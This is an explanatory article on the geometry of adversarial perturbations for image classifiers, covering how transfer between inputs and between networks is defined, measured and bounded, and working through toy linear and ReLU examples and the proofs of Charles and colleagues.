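# Why an adversarial perturbation that fools one neural network at one point may not fool another

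## What is an adversarial direction, and what does it mean for one to transfer?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that makes a classifier give the wrong label. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) made barely visible changes to photographs that caused AlexNet, then a leading image-recognition network, to label them "ostrich" whatever they showed. They also found that inputs altered to fool one network sometimes fooled a second, even when the second had been trained on entirely different images. Researchers call this transfer. It worries people who deploy such systems because an attacker can prepare the input on their own network. But transfer often fails, and how often depends heavily on the two networks involved.

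A classifier is a function $h$ that takes an input $x$, which is a list of numbers, and returns a label. An image from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 by 28 pixels, so it is a list of 784 brightness values, or a point in a space of 784 dimensions. All the points that $h$ labels "seven" make up its decision region for seven, and the decision boundary is the set of points where $h$ switches from one label to another. We could draw these regions like countries on a map if the input had only two numbers, but a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528.

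### The direction and the size of the step

The barest definition comes from Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018), in *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*. Take an input $x$ with correct label $y$. A vector $v$ is an adversarial direction for $h$ at $(x, y)$ if $h(x) = y$ and there is some $c > 0$ for which

$$h(x + cv) \neq y.$$

The step $cv$ is the adversarial perturbation, and the point $x + cv$ is the adversarial example. The condition $h(x) = y$ rules out inputs that the classifier already gets wrong.

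The definition is very permissive because it does not limit $c$. Consider a flat boundary between two classes labelled $+1$ and $-1$, so that $h(x) = \mathrm{sign}(\langle w, x\rangle + b)$. The classifier is right at $x$ when $m = y(\langle w, x\rangle + b)$ is positive. A step $cv$ changes $m$ to $m + c\,y\langle w, v\rangle$. If $y\langle w, v\rangle$ is negative, however slightly, the label flips once $c$ exceeds $m / |\langle w, v\rangle|$. So half of all directions are adversarial at $x$, including some that run almost parallel to the boundary and need an enormous step to reach it. With images, such a step would leave the range of valid pixel values long before it reached the boundary. A proof that two classifiers share an adversarial direction, such as the one Charles and colleagues give for linear classifiers and some two-layer networks, therefore does not by itself show that a small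 change will fool both, which requires a separate argument about the size of the step.

Experiments nearly always limit the size of the perturbation. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (Katzir and Elovici, 2021) uses a definition from earlier work, in which $x' = x + \delta$ is adversarial when $f(x') \neq f(x)$ and $\|\delta\| \leq \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a fixed limit. The effect of this limit depends on the norm. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, while the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, so an ℓ∞ limit lets every pixel change slightly. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of more than a hundred attack methods, sets the ℓ∞ limit at 16/255, so no colour value may change by more than 16 of its 255 steps. If all 150,528 values change by that much, the perturbation has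 a Euclidean length of about 24, on a scale where each value runs from 0 to 1.

Such small changes can have a large effect because their effects add up across inputs. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, considered a linear score with $n$ inputs whose weights have average magnitude $m$. Shifting every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases the score raises it by $\epsilon m n$. The effect therefore grows with the number of inputs, while the ℓ∞ size of the change remains $\epsilon$.

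In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) define the minimum distance for a direction $d$ of length 1 as the length of the shortest step along $d$ that changes the label. If this distance is finite, $d$ is an adversarial direction under the unlimited definition. If it is at most $\epsilon$ (in the same norm), $d$ also yields a perturbation within the budget, as the capped definition requires.

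### How to compute a perturbation

Most methods use the input gradient. Training a network means lowering a loss $J$, a number that is large when the network is confidently wrong. An attacker leaves the network alone and changes the input so as to raise $J$. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ is the direction in which $J$ rises fastest at $x$, and the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step along its signs:

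$$\delta = \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J).$$

Every coordinate moves by the full $\epsilon$, up or down. This would be the best step within an ℓ∞ budget if the loss were linear in $x$. For an ℓ2 budget, the step is the gradient itself, rescaled to length $\epsilon$.

Real loss functions are curved, so a longer search works better on the network under attack. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) credits one such search, projected gradient descent, to Madry and colleagues. The attacker takes many small steps, recomputes the gradient after each, and moves the result back inside the budget whenever it falls outside. The usual version, as described in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025), starts from a random point inside the budget rather than from $x$.

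A longer search can produce perturbations that fool the original network more often but other networks less often. Wang and colleagues computed perturbations on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, for 1,000 photographs. Perturbations computed in one step fooled ResNet-50 on 49.2% of them, and those computed in ten smaller steps, starting from the photograph, fooled it on 99.6%. But the success rate fell from 11.9% with one step to 7.5% with ten on a vision transformer, which has a quite different design, and from 54.6% to 36.5% on VGG-16, another convolutional network. The usual explanation is overfitting, in which the repeated steps exploit details of the first network's boundary that the second does not have. Newer variants of the multi-step method lose much less of their success on other networks. One of them, GRA, fooled ResNet-50 on 97.5% of the photographs and the transformer on 46.3%,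 so the plain method's 7.5% is not an upper limit.

### Transfer to another point, transfer to another network

Charles and colleagues use the word "transfer" for two different things. Suppose someone finds a perturbation $\delta$ that makes a network $f_S$, the source, misclassify the input $x$. The perturbation transfers between points if $f_S$ also gets $z + \delta$ wrong for a different input $z$. It transfers between networks if a different network $f_T$, the target, gets $x + \delta$ wrong. Neither kind of transfer implies the other. A perturbation might fool one network on thousands of images but not fool a second network on any of them, or it might fool every available network on one photograph and none of them on the next.

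Suppose a source network and a target network $f_T$ both label $x$ correctly as $y$. The perturbed input $x' = x + \delta$ transfers exactly when $f_T(x') \neq y$, that is, when $x'$ lies outside the target's decision region for $y$. The source is used only to choose $x'$. Katzir and Elovici express the condition for transfer as $x$ and $x'$ lying on different sides of some decision boundary of the target.

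This is nearly true by definition, but it explains how transfer can be asymmetric between networks with similar boundaries. An early explanation of transfer held that separately trained networks have similar boundaries. Critics objected that similarity should make transfer equally likely in both directions, which it is not. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* (Yu, Gu and colleagues, 2023) reports that perturbations from ResNet-50 fooled the transformer ViT-B/16 in 2.34% of cases, while perturbations from ViT-B/16 fooled ResNet-50 in 10.20%. Similar boundaries are compatible with this difference because swapping source and target changes which points are tested, and two boundaries can be close together at some points and far apart at others.

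*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) plots the labels that five networks gave to points on a flat slice through input space around a photograph of an anemone fish. VGG-16's region for the correct label contained a small hole where VGG-16 got the answer wrong. The other four networks had no such hole, so an adversarial example that lands there fools VGG-16 but stays well inside the correct region of the others.

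Along a line from $x$, a network can go from right to wrong and back to right, so a longer step does not always fool it. If neither network returns to the right answer, a step fools both once it is longer than each network's minimum distance to its decision boundary along that line. Tramèr and colleagues call the difference between those two distances the inter-boundary distance. When it is small, a step that goes only slightly past the source network's boundary also crosses the target's.

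### Any wrong label, or a particular one

An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the network gives a label chosen in advance. Targeted attacks are much harder to transfer because $x'$ must land in the target network's region for the chosen label, rather than anywhere outside the region for the correct one.

In 2016, Liu and colleagues compared untargeted and targeted transfer on 100 photographs that all five of their networks classified correctly. Untargeted perturbations, which were fairly large, made the second network misclassify 61% to 95% of the altered images, depending on the pair of networks. Targeted perturbations of about the same size made the second network give the chosen label on 0% to 4%. Attack methods have since improved a great deal. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, perturbations were computed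 on ResNet-50 with a method called L2T, which transforms the image before computing gradients. They made VGG-16 give the chosen label on 80.5% of the photographs and made the vision transformer give it on 41.5%.

Katzir and Elovici use "targeted transfer" more loosely, counting it whenever the two networks agree on the wrong label, whether or not the attacker chose that label. They trained 100 target networks that differed from the source only in their random starting weights. On MNIST, the average untargeted rate was 8% and the rate of agreement on the wrong label was 2%. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the figures were 36% and 23%. These rates are low for such closely related networks, probably largely because the attack produces points very close to the source's boundary. If the target's boundary is even slightly displaced, such a point can fall on the correct side.

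### Counting

The most common measure of transfer between networks is the fraction $Q/P$, in Gu and colleagues' notation, where $P$ is the number of adversarial examples that fool the source and $Q$ is the number of those that also fool the target. Careful experimenters first discard every input that either network gets wrong without a perturbation, since an error there is not evidence of transfer. Yu and colleagues, for instance, kept 5,000 photographs that all of their source networks classified correctly.

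Other works use different denominators. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) tests programs that distinguish manipulated images from authentic ones. It divides by all the manipulated images that the target detected before the attack, whether or not the perturbation fooled the source. This excludes manipulated images that the target missed even without the attack. Wang and colleagues' formula divides by all the adversarial examples.

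The choice can change the result a lot. Suppose a source network classifies 1,000 images correctly and a target network classifies 900 of them correctly. Among those 900, the perturbations fool the source on 300 images, and they also fool the target on 150 of those 300. On the other 600, the perturbations don't fool the source, but they fool the target on 30. The target misclassifies the remaining 100 images both with and without the perturbations.

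| What one divides by | Who counts this way | Rate in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs both networks get right, where the perturbation fools the source | Yu and colleagues | 150 of 300, or 50% |
| Inputs the target gets right before the attack | *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* | 180 of 900, or 20% |
| All perturbed inputs | Wang and colleagues | 280 of 1,000, or 28% |

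The same two networks and the same perturbations give transfer rates of 50%, 20% or 28%, so rates from different papers are hard to compare even when the perturbation budgets match. Comparisons within one paper are usually safer.

### The first reports

Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest perturbation in ℓ2 that would produce a given wrong label while keeping every pixel within its valid range. They set no fixed limit on the perturbation's size. To test transfer, they split the 60,000 MNIST training images in half and trained a small network of the same design on each half. Then they perturbed the test images to fool the first network and gave them to the second.

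The second network misclassified 5.9% of the images with minimal perturbations, compared with 2.1% of the clean test images and 2.4% of images with random noise of about the same strength, so there was only a little transfer. Lengthening the perturbations from an average of about 0.06 per pixel to 0.1 raised the error to 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of that strength. The boundary test explains this increase. A minimal perturbation stops just past the source's boundary, so it doesn't fool a target whose boundary lies a little farther out, but a longer step in the same direction crosses both boundaries.

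Transfer in their experiments was also asymmetric. Perturbations made for a network with two hidden layers raised a linear classifier's error rate from 6.7% to 28.9%. Perturbations of similar size made for the linear classifier gave the network an error rate of only 2%.

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial inputs might be extremely rare yet lie close to almost every ordinary input, as the rational numbers do among the reals. Goodfellow and colleagues rejected this a year later, arguing that if adversarial inputs were isolated points, it would be hard to explain why different networks misclassify the same ones. They proposed that networks behave in a largely linear way, so a long enough step with any positive component along the loss gradient will fool them. Different networks trained for one task would all resemble the same linear classifier, and would therefore be vulnerable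 along the same directions.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the idea by checking whether networks agree on the wrong label. They made adversarial digits using a deep network and gave the ones that fooled it to two shallow classifiers, one linear and the other an RBF network. An RBF network is far from linear because its score depends on the distance from a central point. The linear classifier gave the deep network's wrong label 54.6% of the time, and the RBF network 16.0%. Much of that difference arose because the two classifiers made errors at different rates. On digits that both the deep network and the shallow classifier got wrong, agreement was 84.6% for the linear classifier and 54.3% for the RBF network. These results support a shared linear component, though they granted that it did not explain every error that transferred.

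They also drew the stronger conclusion that a perturbation should carry over from one clean input to another, because the direction matters more than the particular point. The agreement test does not provide evidence for or against this, because it gave different classifiers the same perturbed digits and never moved a perturbation to a new digit. The conclusion relies on linearity, so it holds only to the extent that the boundary is close to flat.

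## Why can a direction that fools a network at one point fail at another point or in another network?

If a classifier's boundary is flat, a direction that fools it at one point fools it at every correctly classified point of the same class, including points outside the training data. A step $cv$ changes the score of a flat classifier $h(x) = \mathrm{sign}(\langle w, x\rangle + b)$ by $c\,\langle w, v\rangle$, which doesn't depend on $x$. If $\langle w, v\rangle$ is negative, a long enough step along $v$ fools $h$ at every correctly classified point labelled $+1$. Otherwise, no step along $v$ fools it at any of them. The signs swap for points labelled $-1$, so a direction that fools $h$ on one class never fools it on the other.

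When the boundary is flat, the length of the step needed to cross it is proportional to the score, so a point ten times as far from the boundary needs a step ten times as long. Under a budget $\epsilon$, a perturbation can therefore succeed at one point and fall short at another. A longer step fixes that kind of failure, and for any finite set of points, a single length works for the whole class.

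### Two flat boundaries

A direction can still fail when it moves from one flat classifier to another. Take three training points in the plane: $(-1, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$ with label $+1$, and $(0, -1)$ with label $-1$. Many straight lines separate the two classes. Two of them belong to the classifiers

$$h_1(x) = \mathrm{sign}(6x_1 + 4x_2 + 3), \qquad h_2(x) = \mathrm{sign}(-6x_1 + 4x_2 + 3).$$

The scores at the three points are 1, 13 and −1 for $h_1$, and 13, 1 and −1 for $h_2$, so both classifiers label all three points correctly. The shortest path from a $+1$ point to the boundary of $h_1$ is perpendicular to that boundary, along $v = (-3, -2)$. Adding $cv$ to a point lowers its $h_1$ score by $26c$, so $h_1$ misclassifies $(-1, 1)$ once $c$ passes 1/26 and $(1, 1)$ once $c$ passes 1/2. The same perturbation raises the $h_2$ score by $10c$, which moves both points deeper into the $+1$ region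 of $h_2$, so no step along $v$ makes $h_2$ misclassify them.

Charles and colleagues draw this case with two straight boundaries, where moving perpendicular to either classifier's boundary changes no labels for the other. A direction $v$ fools both classifiers at $+1$ points exactly when $\langle w_1, v\rangle$ and $\langle w_2, v\rangle$ are both negative. A direction picked at random from those that fool $h_1$ also fools $h_2$ with probability $1 - \theta/180°$, where $\theta$ is the angle between $w_1$ and $w_2$. In the example, $\theta$ is about 113°, so the probability is about 37%.

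By contrast, the perpendicular direction fools the other classifier if $\theta$ is below 90° and fails completely otherwise. This condition is the same whichever classifier is the source. So when two flat boundaries separate two classes and nothing limits the step, perpendicular directions transfer both ways or neither way. Something else, such as a limit on the step or boundaries that aren't flat, must explain the lopsided transfer rates that researchers measure between real networks.

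Some directions fool both $h_1$ and $h_2$. Moving straight down, along $(0, -1)$, lowers each score by 4 per unit. This direction is perpendicular to the max-margin boundary, the line $x_2 = 0$, which leaves the widest possible gap between the classes. Charles and colleagues prove that this direction fools every flat classifier that fits the three points.

### Two curved boundaries

Curvature can also make a direction fool a network at one point but not at another point of the same class. Real networks are susceptible to this failure. Katzir and Elovici attribute adversarial examples to the shape of the particular classifier's boundary, which they describe as far from spherical around a correctly classified input. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) found curvature of both signs at every boundary point they measured.

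A second drawing by Charles and colleagues shows two classifiers, $h_1$ and $h_2$, whose curved boundaries separate the same two groups of points. The arrow $v_1$ fools $h_1$ at every $+1$ point but does not fool $h_2$ at those points. The arrow $v_2$ fools $h_2$ at one $-1$ point, but it fails at some of the other $-1$ points for $h_2$ and at all of them for $h_1$.

They remark that adversarial directions are difficult to study when networks have "arbitrarily complicated decision boundaries", and then restrict the networks they consider until they can prove something. The drawing has no formulas behind it, so a reader has to take the shapes on trust. A network with two hidden units can produce the same failures, and anyone can check them by hand.

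### A network whose decision region is a strip

Keep the three training points. Network A is a ReLU network, one whose units output $\max(0, z)$:

$$f(x) = \max(0,\, x_1 - \tfrac12) + \max(0,\, -x_1 - \tfrac12).$$

It gives the label $+1$ when $f(x)$ is positive and $-1$ otherwise. The first unit is active to the right of $x_1 = \tfrac12$, and the second to the left of $x_1 = -\tfrac12$. Both output zero between those lines, so the decision region for $-1$ is the vertical strip $|x_1| \leq \tfrac12$, and the region for $+1$ is everything outside it. Classifier B has a flat decision boundary and gives the label $\mathrm{sign}(x_2)$.

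Network A and classifier B both fit the data. Network A has $f = \tfrac12$ at $(-1, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$, and $f = 0$ at $(0, -1)$. Classifier B has scores of 1, 1 and −1 at the same points.

The example adapts one that Charles and colleagues give in an appendix. Network A uses corrected weights because the weights printed in their preprint give $f$ = 1/4, 7/4 and 1/4 at the three points, so all three would get the same label.

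Now start at $(-1, 1)$ and move right, along $v = (1, 0)$. After a step of $c$ the point is $(-1 + c,\, 1)$. Network A gets it wrong when this point lies in the strip, that is, when

$$|-1 + c| \leq \tfrac12, \quad\text{or}\quad \tfrac12 \leq c \leq \tfrac32.$$

A step of 0.4 is too short to change the label. A step of 1 lands in the middle of the strip and changes it, but a step of 1.6 comes out on the far side, where the label is $+1$ again. A step of 2 reaches $(1, 1)$, a training point with label $+1$. This can't happen with a flat boundary between two classes, because once a step is long enough to change the label, any longer step in the same direction also changes it.

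The same direction $v$ moves $(1, 1)$ to $(1 + c,\, 1)$. Since $1 + c > \tfrac12$ for every positive $c$, the point stays to the right of the strip, so $v$ never fools network A there, even though $(1, 1)$ has the same label and score as $(-1, 1)$. It also never fools network B at either point, because a horizontal step leaves $x_2$ at 1.

The direction that works best on B also fails completely on A. Moving a distance $c$ along $(0, -1)$ from either $+1$ point gives $x_2 = 1 - c$, so B makes an error once $c$ exceeds 1. But $x_1$ stays at $-1$ or $1$, so $f$ stays at $\tfrac12$ and A's label never changes.

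| Direction | Fools A at (−1, 1) | Fools A at (1, 1) | Fools B at both points |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | for c from ½ to 1½ | never | never |
| (−1, 0) | never | for c from ½ to 1½ | never |
| (0, −1) | never | never | for c above 1 |
| (1, −2) | for c from ½ to 1½ | never | for c above ½ |
| (−1, −2) | never | for c from ½ to 1½ | for c above ½ |

No row of the table has a success in both columns for A, and no other choice of direction would produce one. Let $v = (v_1, v_2)$ be any vector. To fool A at $(-1, 1)$, some positive $c$ must satisfy $|-1 + cv_1| \leq \tfrac12$. This requires $cv_1 \geq \tfrac12$, so $v_1$ must be positive. To fool A at $(1, 1)$, some positive $c$ must satisfy $|1 + cv_1| \leq \tfrac12$. This requires $cv_1 \leq -\tfrac12$, so $v_1$ must be negative. Since $v_1$ can't be both positive and negative, no single direction fools network A at both $+1$ training points.

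The proof holds for steps of any length and for different values of $c$ at the two points, so a larger budget or a separate step size for each input would not help. It also applies to any pair of $+1$ points on opposite sides of the strip. If two $+1$ points are on the same side, every direction that fools A at one also fools it at the other. The class is in effect split into two groups, and A behaves like a flat classifier within each group.

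### Why the strip causes the failure

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and the flat-boundary argument still holds inside each piece. Network A has three pieces. To the right of the strip, $f(x) = x_1 - \tfrac12$, so the gradient is $(1, 0)$ and moving left lowers $f$. To the left of the strip, the gradient is $(-1, 0)$ and moving right lowers $f$. The gradients on the two sides therefore point in opposite directions, whereas a flat classifier has one vector $w$ for the whole plane.

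The proof used only the shape of the decision region, though, so the pieces are not essential. The smooth function $x_1^2 - \tfrac14$ is positive outside the same strip, so a classifier based on it would have no shared direction for the same reason.

The failure also doesn't require a boundary that bends. The boundary of A consists of two parallel straight lines, which have zero curvature everywhere. The direction fails because the lines face opposite ways. "Curved" is a convenient word for boundaries that aren't a single flat surface, but low curvature near each input does not guarantee that one direction will work for a whole class.

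A round boundary shows the same effect more gradually. Suppose the region for $-1$ is a disc of radius $\tfrac12$ around the origin, and the $+1$ points are spread evenly around the circle of radius 1 with the same centre. A straight path from one of these points hits the disc only if it heads within 30° of the direction to the centre, because $\sin 30° = \tfrac12$. A fixed direction therefore fools the classifier at one sixth of the $+1$ points. For a ball in three dimensions, with the points spread evenly over the surrounding sphere, the share drops to about 1 in 15, and in ten dimensions it is about 1 in 3,500.

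Real images are not spread evenly around a ball. Charles and colleagues note earlier work in which a perturbation made for one input fooled the same network on many others, which would be close to impossible in the ball example with hundreds of dimensions. The example is useful mainly as a warning against assuming that a perturbation that works at one point will work at others.

### Directions that do work on both classifiers

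The strip still allows A and B to share an adversarial direction at a single point. At $(-1, 1)$, for example, the direction $(1, -2)$ fools both. A step with $c = 1$ lands on the training point $(0, -1)$, which both classifiers correctly label $-1$, so the step changes the label each one gives.

The same construction works for any two classifiers that both correctly label an input $x$ and another input $x'$ from a different class. The vector $x' - x$ is then an adversarial direction for both at $x$. With images this is a weak attack, since it amounts to replacing a picture of a seven with a picture of a one. But it means that, without a limit on the step size, two accurate classifiers always share some adversarial direction at a given input. The particular direction that an attacker computed on the source network can still fail, and so can a single direction used for a whole class.

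A limit on the perturbation's size, called a budget, makes it harder to fool both networks at once. Fooling A at $(-1, 1)$ takes a sideways move of $\tfrac12$, and fooling B takes a downward move of just over 1. A perturbation that fools both must combine these moves, so its Euclidean length must be just over $\sqrt{1.25}$, or about 1.12. With a Euclidean budget of 1.1, an attacker could fool either network but not both with one perturbation. An ℓ∞ budget of 1.1 would be enough for both, because that norm counts only the larger of the two moves. So whether a shared perturbation exists within the budget can depend on the norm, even when the networks, the input and the numerical budget stay the same.

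The $-1$ class is also much easier to fool with a single direction than the $+1$ class. From any point in the strip, every direction with a sideways component eventually leads out of it, so $(1, 0)$ fools network A at all its $-1$ points. The strip is convex, meaning that it contains the whole segment between any two of its points, and Charles and colleagues prove a general result about shared directions for classes with convex regions. The region for $+1$ is not convex, since the segment from $(-1, 1)$ to $(1, 1)$ passes through the strip.

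Even for the $-1$ class, a direction computed on one classifier may fail on the other. Moving straight up from $(0, -1)$ fools B once $c$ exceeds 1, but it does not fool A because the point never leaves the strip. The appendix example was meant to demonstrate this failure. The max-margin direction works on every flat classifier that fits the data but has no effect on the ReLU network. The step $(1, 0)$ fools A but does not change B's output. An attacker who relied on gradients would not find $(1, 0)$ here, because $f$ is constant inside the strip and its gradient there is zero.

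### The same behaviour in trained networks

Two of network A's oddities have counterparts in the image classifiers that Liu and colleagues studied in 2016. One is the window of step lengths from ½ to 1½. Liu and colleagues searched for the shortest step along a fixed gradient direction that would fool two networks together. They tried every length in increments of 0.1, because the steps that produce adversarial images may fall into several separate intervals. Repeatedly halving the interval that contains the shortest length would be faster, but it is only reliable if every longer step also works.

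A real network can also make errors in opposite directions, as network A does at $(0, -1)$ when the point moves left or right. One flat boundary can't produce this, because $v$ and $-v$ can't both lower the same score. Liu and colleagues moved a photograph of an anemone fish along the gradient direction of VGG-16 and then the opposite way, which at first makes the correct label more probable. Both routes reached the boundary much sooner than a random direction did. They attribute this to nonlinearity, since the gradient changes as the image changes, and a step that began by raising the probability of the correct label stops doing so. The boundary plot alone would not prove this, because with a thousand possible labels, several flat boundaries can close off a region on opposite sides. But Liu and colleagues also plotted the probability along the way, and that plot fits their explanation.

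Their search over step lengths found no failure as complete as that of $(1, 0)$ on B. For each of their 100 photographs, some step along the gradient direction of VGG-16 fooled both VGG-16 and ResNet-152. But fooling both networks on every photograph required root-mean-square changes of up to about 81 on the 0-to-255 scale of colour values, far above the limit of 16 in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues. Changes that large seriously damage a photograph, so it isn't surprising that a network eventually gets it wrong. The practical obstacle for these two networks was therefore the distance to the second boundary.

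A direction computed from a network can also miss that same network's decision boundary. *Adversarial Examples, Uncertainty, and Transfer Testing Robustness* (2017) suggests this may be why the fast gradient sign method did poorly on MNIST against a hybrid network that ends in a Gaussian process, a statistical model that can bend its boundary around the training examples. The method fixes its direction at the start. If the classifier is far from linear, the direction that reduces its confidence fastest may lead away from the familiar examples of one class without leading towards the other class, so the label stays correct. This explanation is only a plausible guess, because it rests on a two-dimensional sketch and the results on CIFAR-10 did not quite match those on MNIST.

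In a larger experiment, Charles and colleagues tested whether perturbations transfer between flat classifiers and networks. They trained 50 modest neural networks and 50 linear support vector machines (the flat classifiers), each on 10,000 random MNIST images. They computed perturbations on each model with 40 gradient steps, at ℓ∞ limits from 0.01 to 0.40 of the brightness range, and tried them on the others. Perturbations from the flat classifiers fooled the networks only slightly better than random noise did. Perturbations from the networks fooled the flat classifiers much better than random noise did, though not as well as perturbations from other flat classifiers.

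They suggest that adversarial directions transfer more readily to classifiers with simpler boundaries. Their MNIST results fit this as a tendency. It can't be a rule, because B has the simplest boundary possible and the direction that network A's gradient gives at $(-1, 1)$ never fools it.

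## Which classifiers are guaranteed to share an adversarial direction?

Charles and colleagues prove that a single direction fools every classifier in a family if the classifiers all label the same training points correctly and their decision regions have a restricted shape. An attacker can compute this direction from the training points without knowing the classifiers' weights.

### Flat classifiers that fit the same data

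Suppose a flat boundary separates the training points $x_1, \dots, x_N$ according to their labels $y_i = \pm 1$. Let $w^*$ be the vector perpendicular to the max-margin boundary, pointing towards the $+1$ side. By the theorem, $-y w^*$ is an adversarial direction at every training point $(x, y)$ for every flat classifier that fits the data. This direction is $-w^*$ for points labelled $+1$ and $w^*$ for points labelled $-1$.

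The proof is short. The standard theory of max-margin classifiers supplies weights $\alpha_i \geq 0$ such that

$$w^* = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i x_i, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i y_i = 0.$$

Let $h(x) = \mathrm{sign}(\langle w, x\rangle + b)$ be any flat classifier that fits the data, so that $y_i(\langle w, x_i\rangle + b) > 0$ for every $i$. Then

$$\langle w, w^*\rangle = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i \langle w, x_i\rangle = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i\big(\langle w, x_i\rangle + b\big) > 0.$$

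The second equality holds because the added terms sum to $b\sum_i \alpha_i y_i$, which is zero. A step of $c$ along $-yw^*$ lowers $y(\langle w, x\rangle + b)$ by $c\langle w, w^*\rangle$, so a long enough step makes $y(\langle w, x\rangle + b)$ negative and changes the predicted label.

The same argument has a geometric form. The two classes carry equal total weight in the sum, so $w^*$ is a positive multiple of $p - q$, where $p$ is a weighted average of $+1$ points and $q$ is a weighted average of $-1$ points. A flat classifier that fits the data gives $p$ a positive score and $q$ a negative one, so its score must fall from $p$ to $q$. The same is true for any other weighted averages of the two classes. For the three points of the previous section, $(-1,1)$ and $(1,1)$ with label $+1$ and $(0,-1)$ with label $-1$, every direction $(t, -2)$ with $-1 \leq t \leq 1$ fools all flat separators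 at both $+1$ points. The max-margin direction is the case $t = 0$.

### How long the step must be

A second theorem bounds the length of the step. Scale $w$ and $w^*$ to length 1, so that scores measure distance from the boundary. Let $\gamma^*$ be the distance from the max-margin boundary to the nearest training point, and let $\gamma_h$ be the same distance for $h$. If $x$ lies on the correct side of $h$ at distance $D$ from its boundary, a step along $-yw^*$ fools $h$ once its length exceeds

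$$\gamma^* \cdot \frac{D}{\gamma_h}.$$

For the training point nearest to the boundary of $h$, the ratio is 1, so a step slightly longer than $\gamma^*$ is enough. Since $\gamma^*$ is half the width of the widest gap between the classes, this step is small only when the classes are close together. The guarantee alone can't explain perturbations much smaller than that gap.

Charles and colleagues go on to say that, for a given training set, one constant step length works for every flat separator and every training point. That doesn't follow from the bound, and it is false in general. Take $(0,1)$ and $(5,3)$ with label $+1$ and $(0,-1)$ with label $-1$. The max-margin direction is vertical. The classifier $\mathrm{sign}(x_1 + \delta x_2)$ fits all three points for any $\delta > 0$, but its boundary is nearly vertical when $\delta$ is small. A downward step from $(5,3)$ must therefore exceed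 $3 + 5/\delta$ to cross it, which is 53 when $\delta = 0.1$ and 503 when $\delta = 0.01$. It is still true that all separators share a common direction, and that a step just over $\gamma^*$ fools each separator at *some* training point.

Some training sets have a common length. For the three points in the previous section, a downward step of 4 fools every flat separator at both $+1$ points. The difference is that directions close to vertical are also shared for those points, whereas in the counterexample a slight tilt to the right gives a direction that does not fool some separators.

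Classifiers with more than two labels often compute one linear score per label and choose the label with the highest score. The theorem extends to these classifiers if we compare two labels at a time. The difference between the scores for labels $k$ and $l$ is a flat classifier that separates the training points of the two classes, so a large enough step along the max-margin direction between them pushes the score for $k$ below the score for $l$ at every training point of class $k$. The classifier then gives a wrong label, but the guarantee covers only untargeted attacks, because the same step may raise a third label's score above the score for $l$.

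### Flat classifiers trained on separate samples

Real classifiers make mistakes on their training data, and two organisations rarely train on the same examples. Charles and colleagues therefore consider two flat classifiers with no bias term, trained independently, each on its own sample of $n$ points from one distribution. All data points have length at most $R$, and both weight vectors have length at most $B$. Each classifier puts all but a fraction $\rho$ of its training points on the correct side, with a score of size at least 1.

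Under these assumptions, with probability at least $1 - 4/n^2$, the two samples contain a set of points $S$ whose max-margin direction fools both classifiers at every point of $S$. From each sample, $S$ includes at least

$$(1 - 2\rho)n - 2BR\sqrt{n} - 4\sqrt{n \ln n}$$

points. The proof uses a standard bound on how much worse a flat classifier can do on new data than on its training data. The bound implies that the first classifier gets most of the second sample right, and vice versa. Discarding every point that either classifier gets wrong leaves a set that both classifiers separate perfectly, and the earlier theorem applies to it.

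For $n = 60{,}000$, $\rho = 0.05$ and $BR = 10$, the three terms are 54,000, about 4,900 and about 3,250. That leaves about 45,900 points from each sample, or 76%. The product $BR$ compares the spread of the data with the distance from the boundary. A point with a score of at least 1 is at least $1/B$ from the boundary, so $BR = 10$ means that the confident points are at least a tenth of $R$ away. If $BR$ rises above about 104, the formula gives a negative number and the theorem guarantees nothing. It also guarantees nothing for samples of 1,000 points with $\rho = 0.05$ and $BR = 10$.

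Two flat classifiers share an adversarial direction unless their weight vectors point in exactly opposite directions, because moving along the vector $-(w_1/\|w_1\| + w_2/\|w_2\|)$ lowers both scores. This direction fools both classifiers at every $+1$ point that both get right, and its negative does the same for the $-1$ points. The theorem is therefore weaker than it may look, since it mostly adds a count of the points that both classifiers get right. The direction also depends on the pair, since $S$ does, so a third classifier might need a different one. But when all the classifiers fit the same data, a single direction fixed in advance works for infinitely many of them.

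### When one class has a convex region

The argument requires only that the decision region for one label, say $-1$, be convex, which is a weaker condition than flatness. Let $v = x_+ - x_-$, where $x_-$ is a training point with label $-1$ and $x_+$ is a training point with label $+1$. Then the direction $v$ fools every classifier that has a convex region for $-1$ and labels these two points correctly, at every point of that region, including points outside the training data.

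To see why, let $C$ be the region for $-1$, and suppose for now that it is closed, meaning that it includes its own boundary. If $v$ failed at some point $x$ in $C$, the whole ray from $x$ in the direction $v$ would stay in $C$. Draw the segment from $x_-$ to a point $x + Nv$ far along that ray. Both ends lie in $C$, so the whole segment does, and one of the points on it is

$$\Big(1 - \frac1N\Big)x_- + \frac1N\,(x + Nv) = x_- + v + \frac{x - x_-}{N}.$$

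As $N$ grows, this point approaches $x_- + v = x_+$. A closed region contains the limit of any convergent sequence of its points, so $C$ would contain $x_+$. This is a contradiction, because the classifier labels $x_+$ as $+1$. In general, a closed convex region that contains a ray also contains the parallel ray from each of its other points, but here the ray from $x_-$ passes through $x_+$, which is outside $C$.

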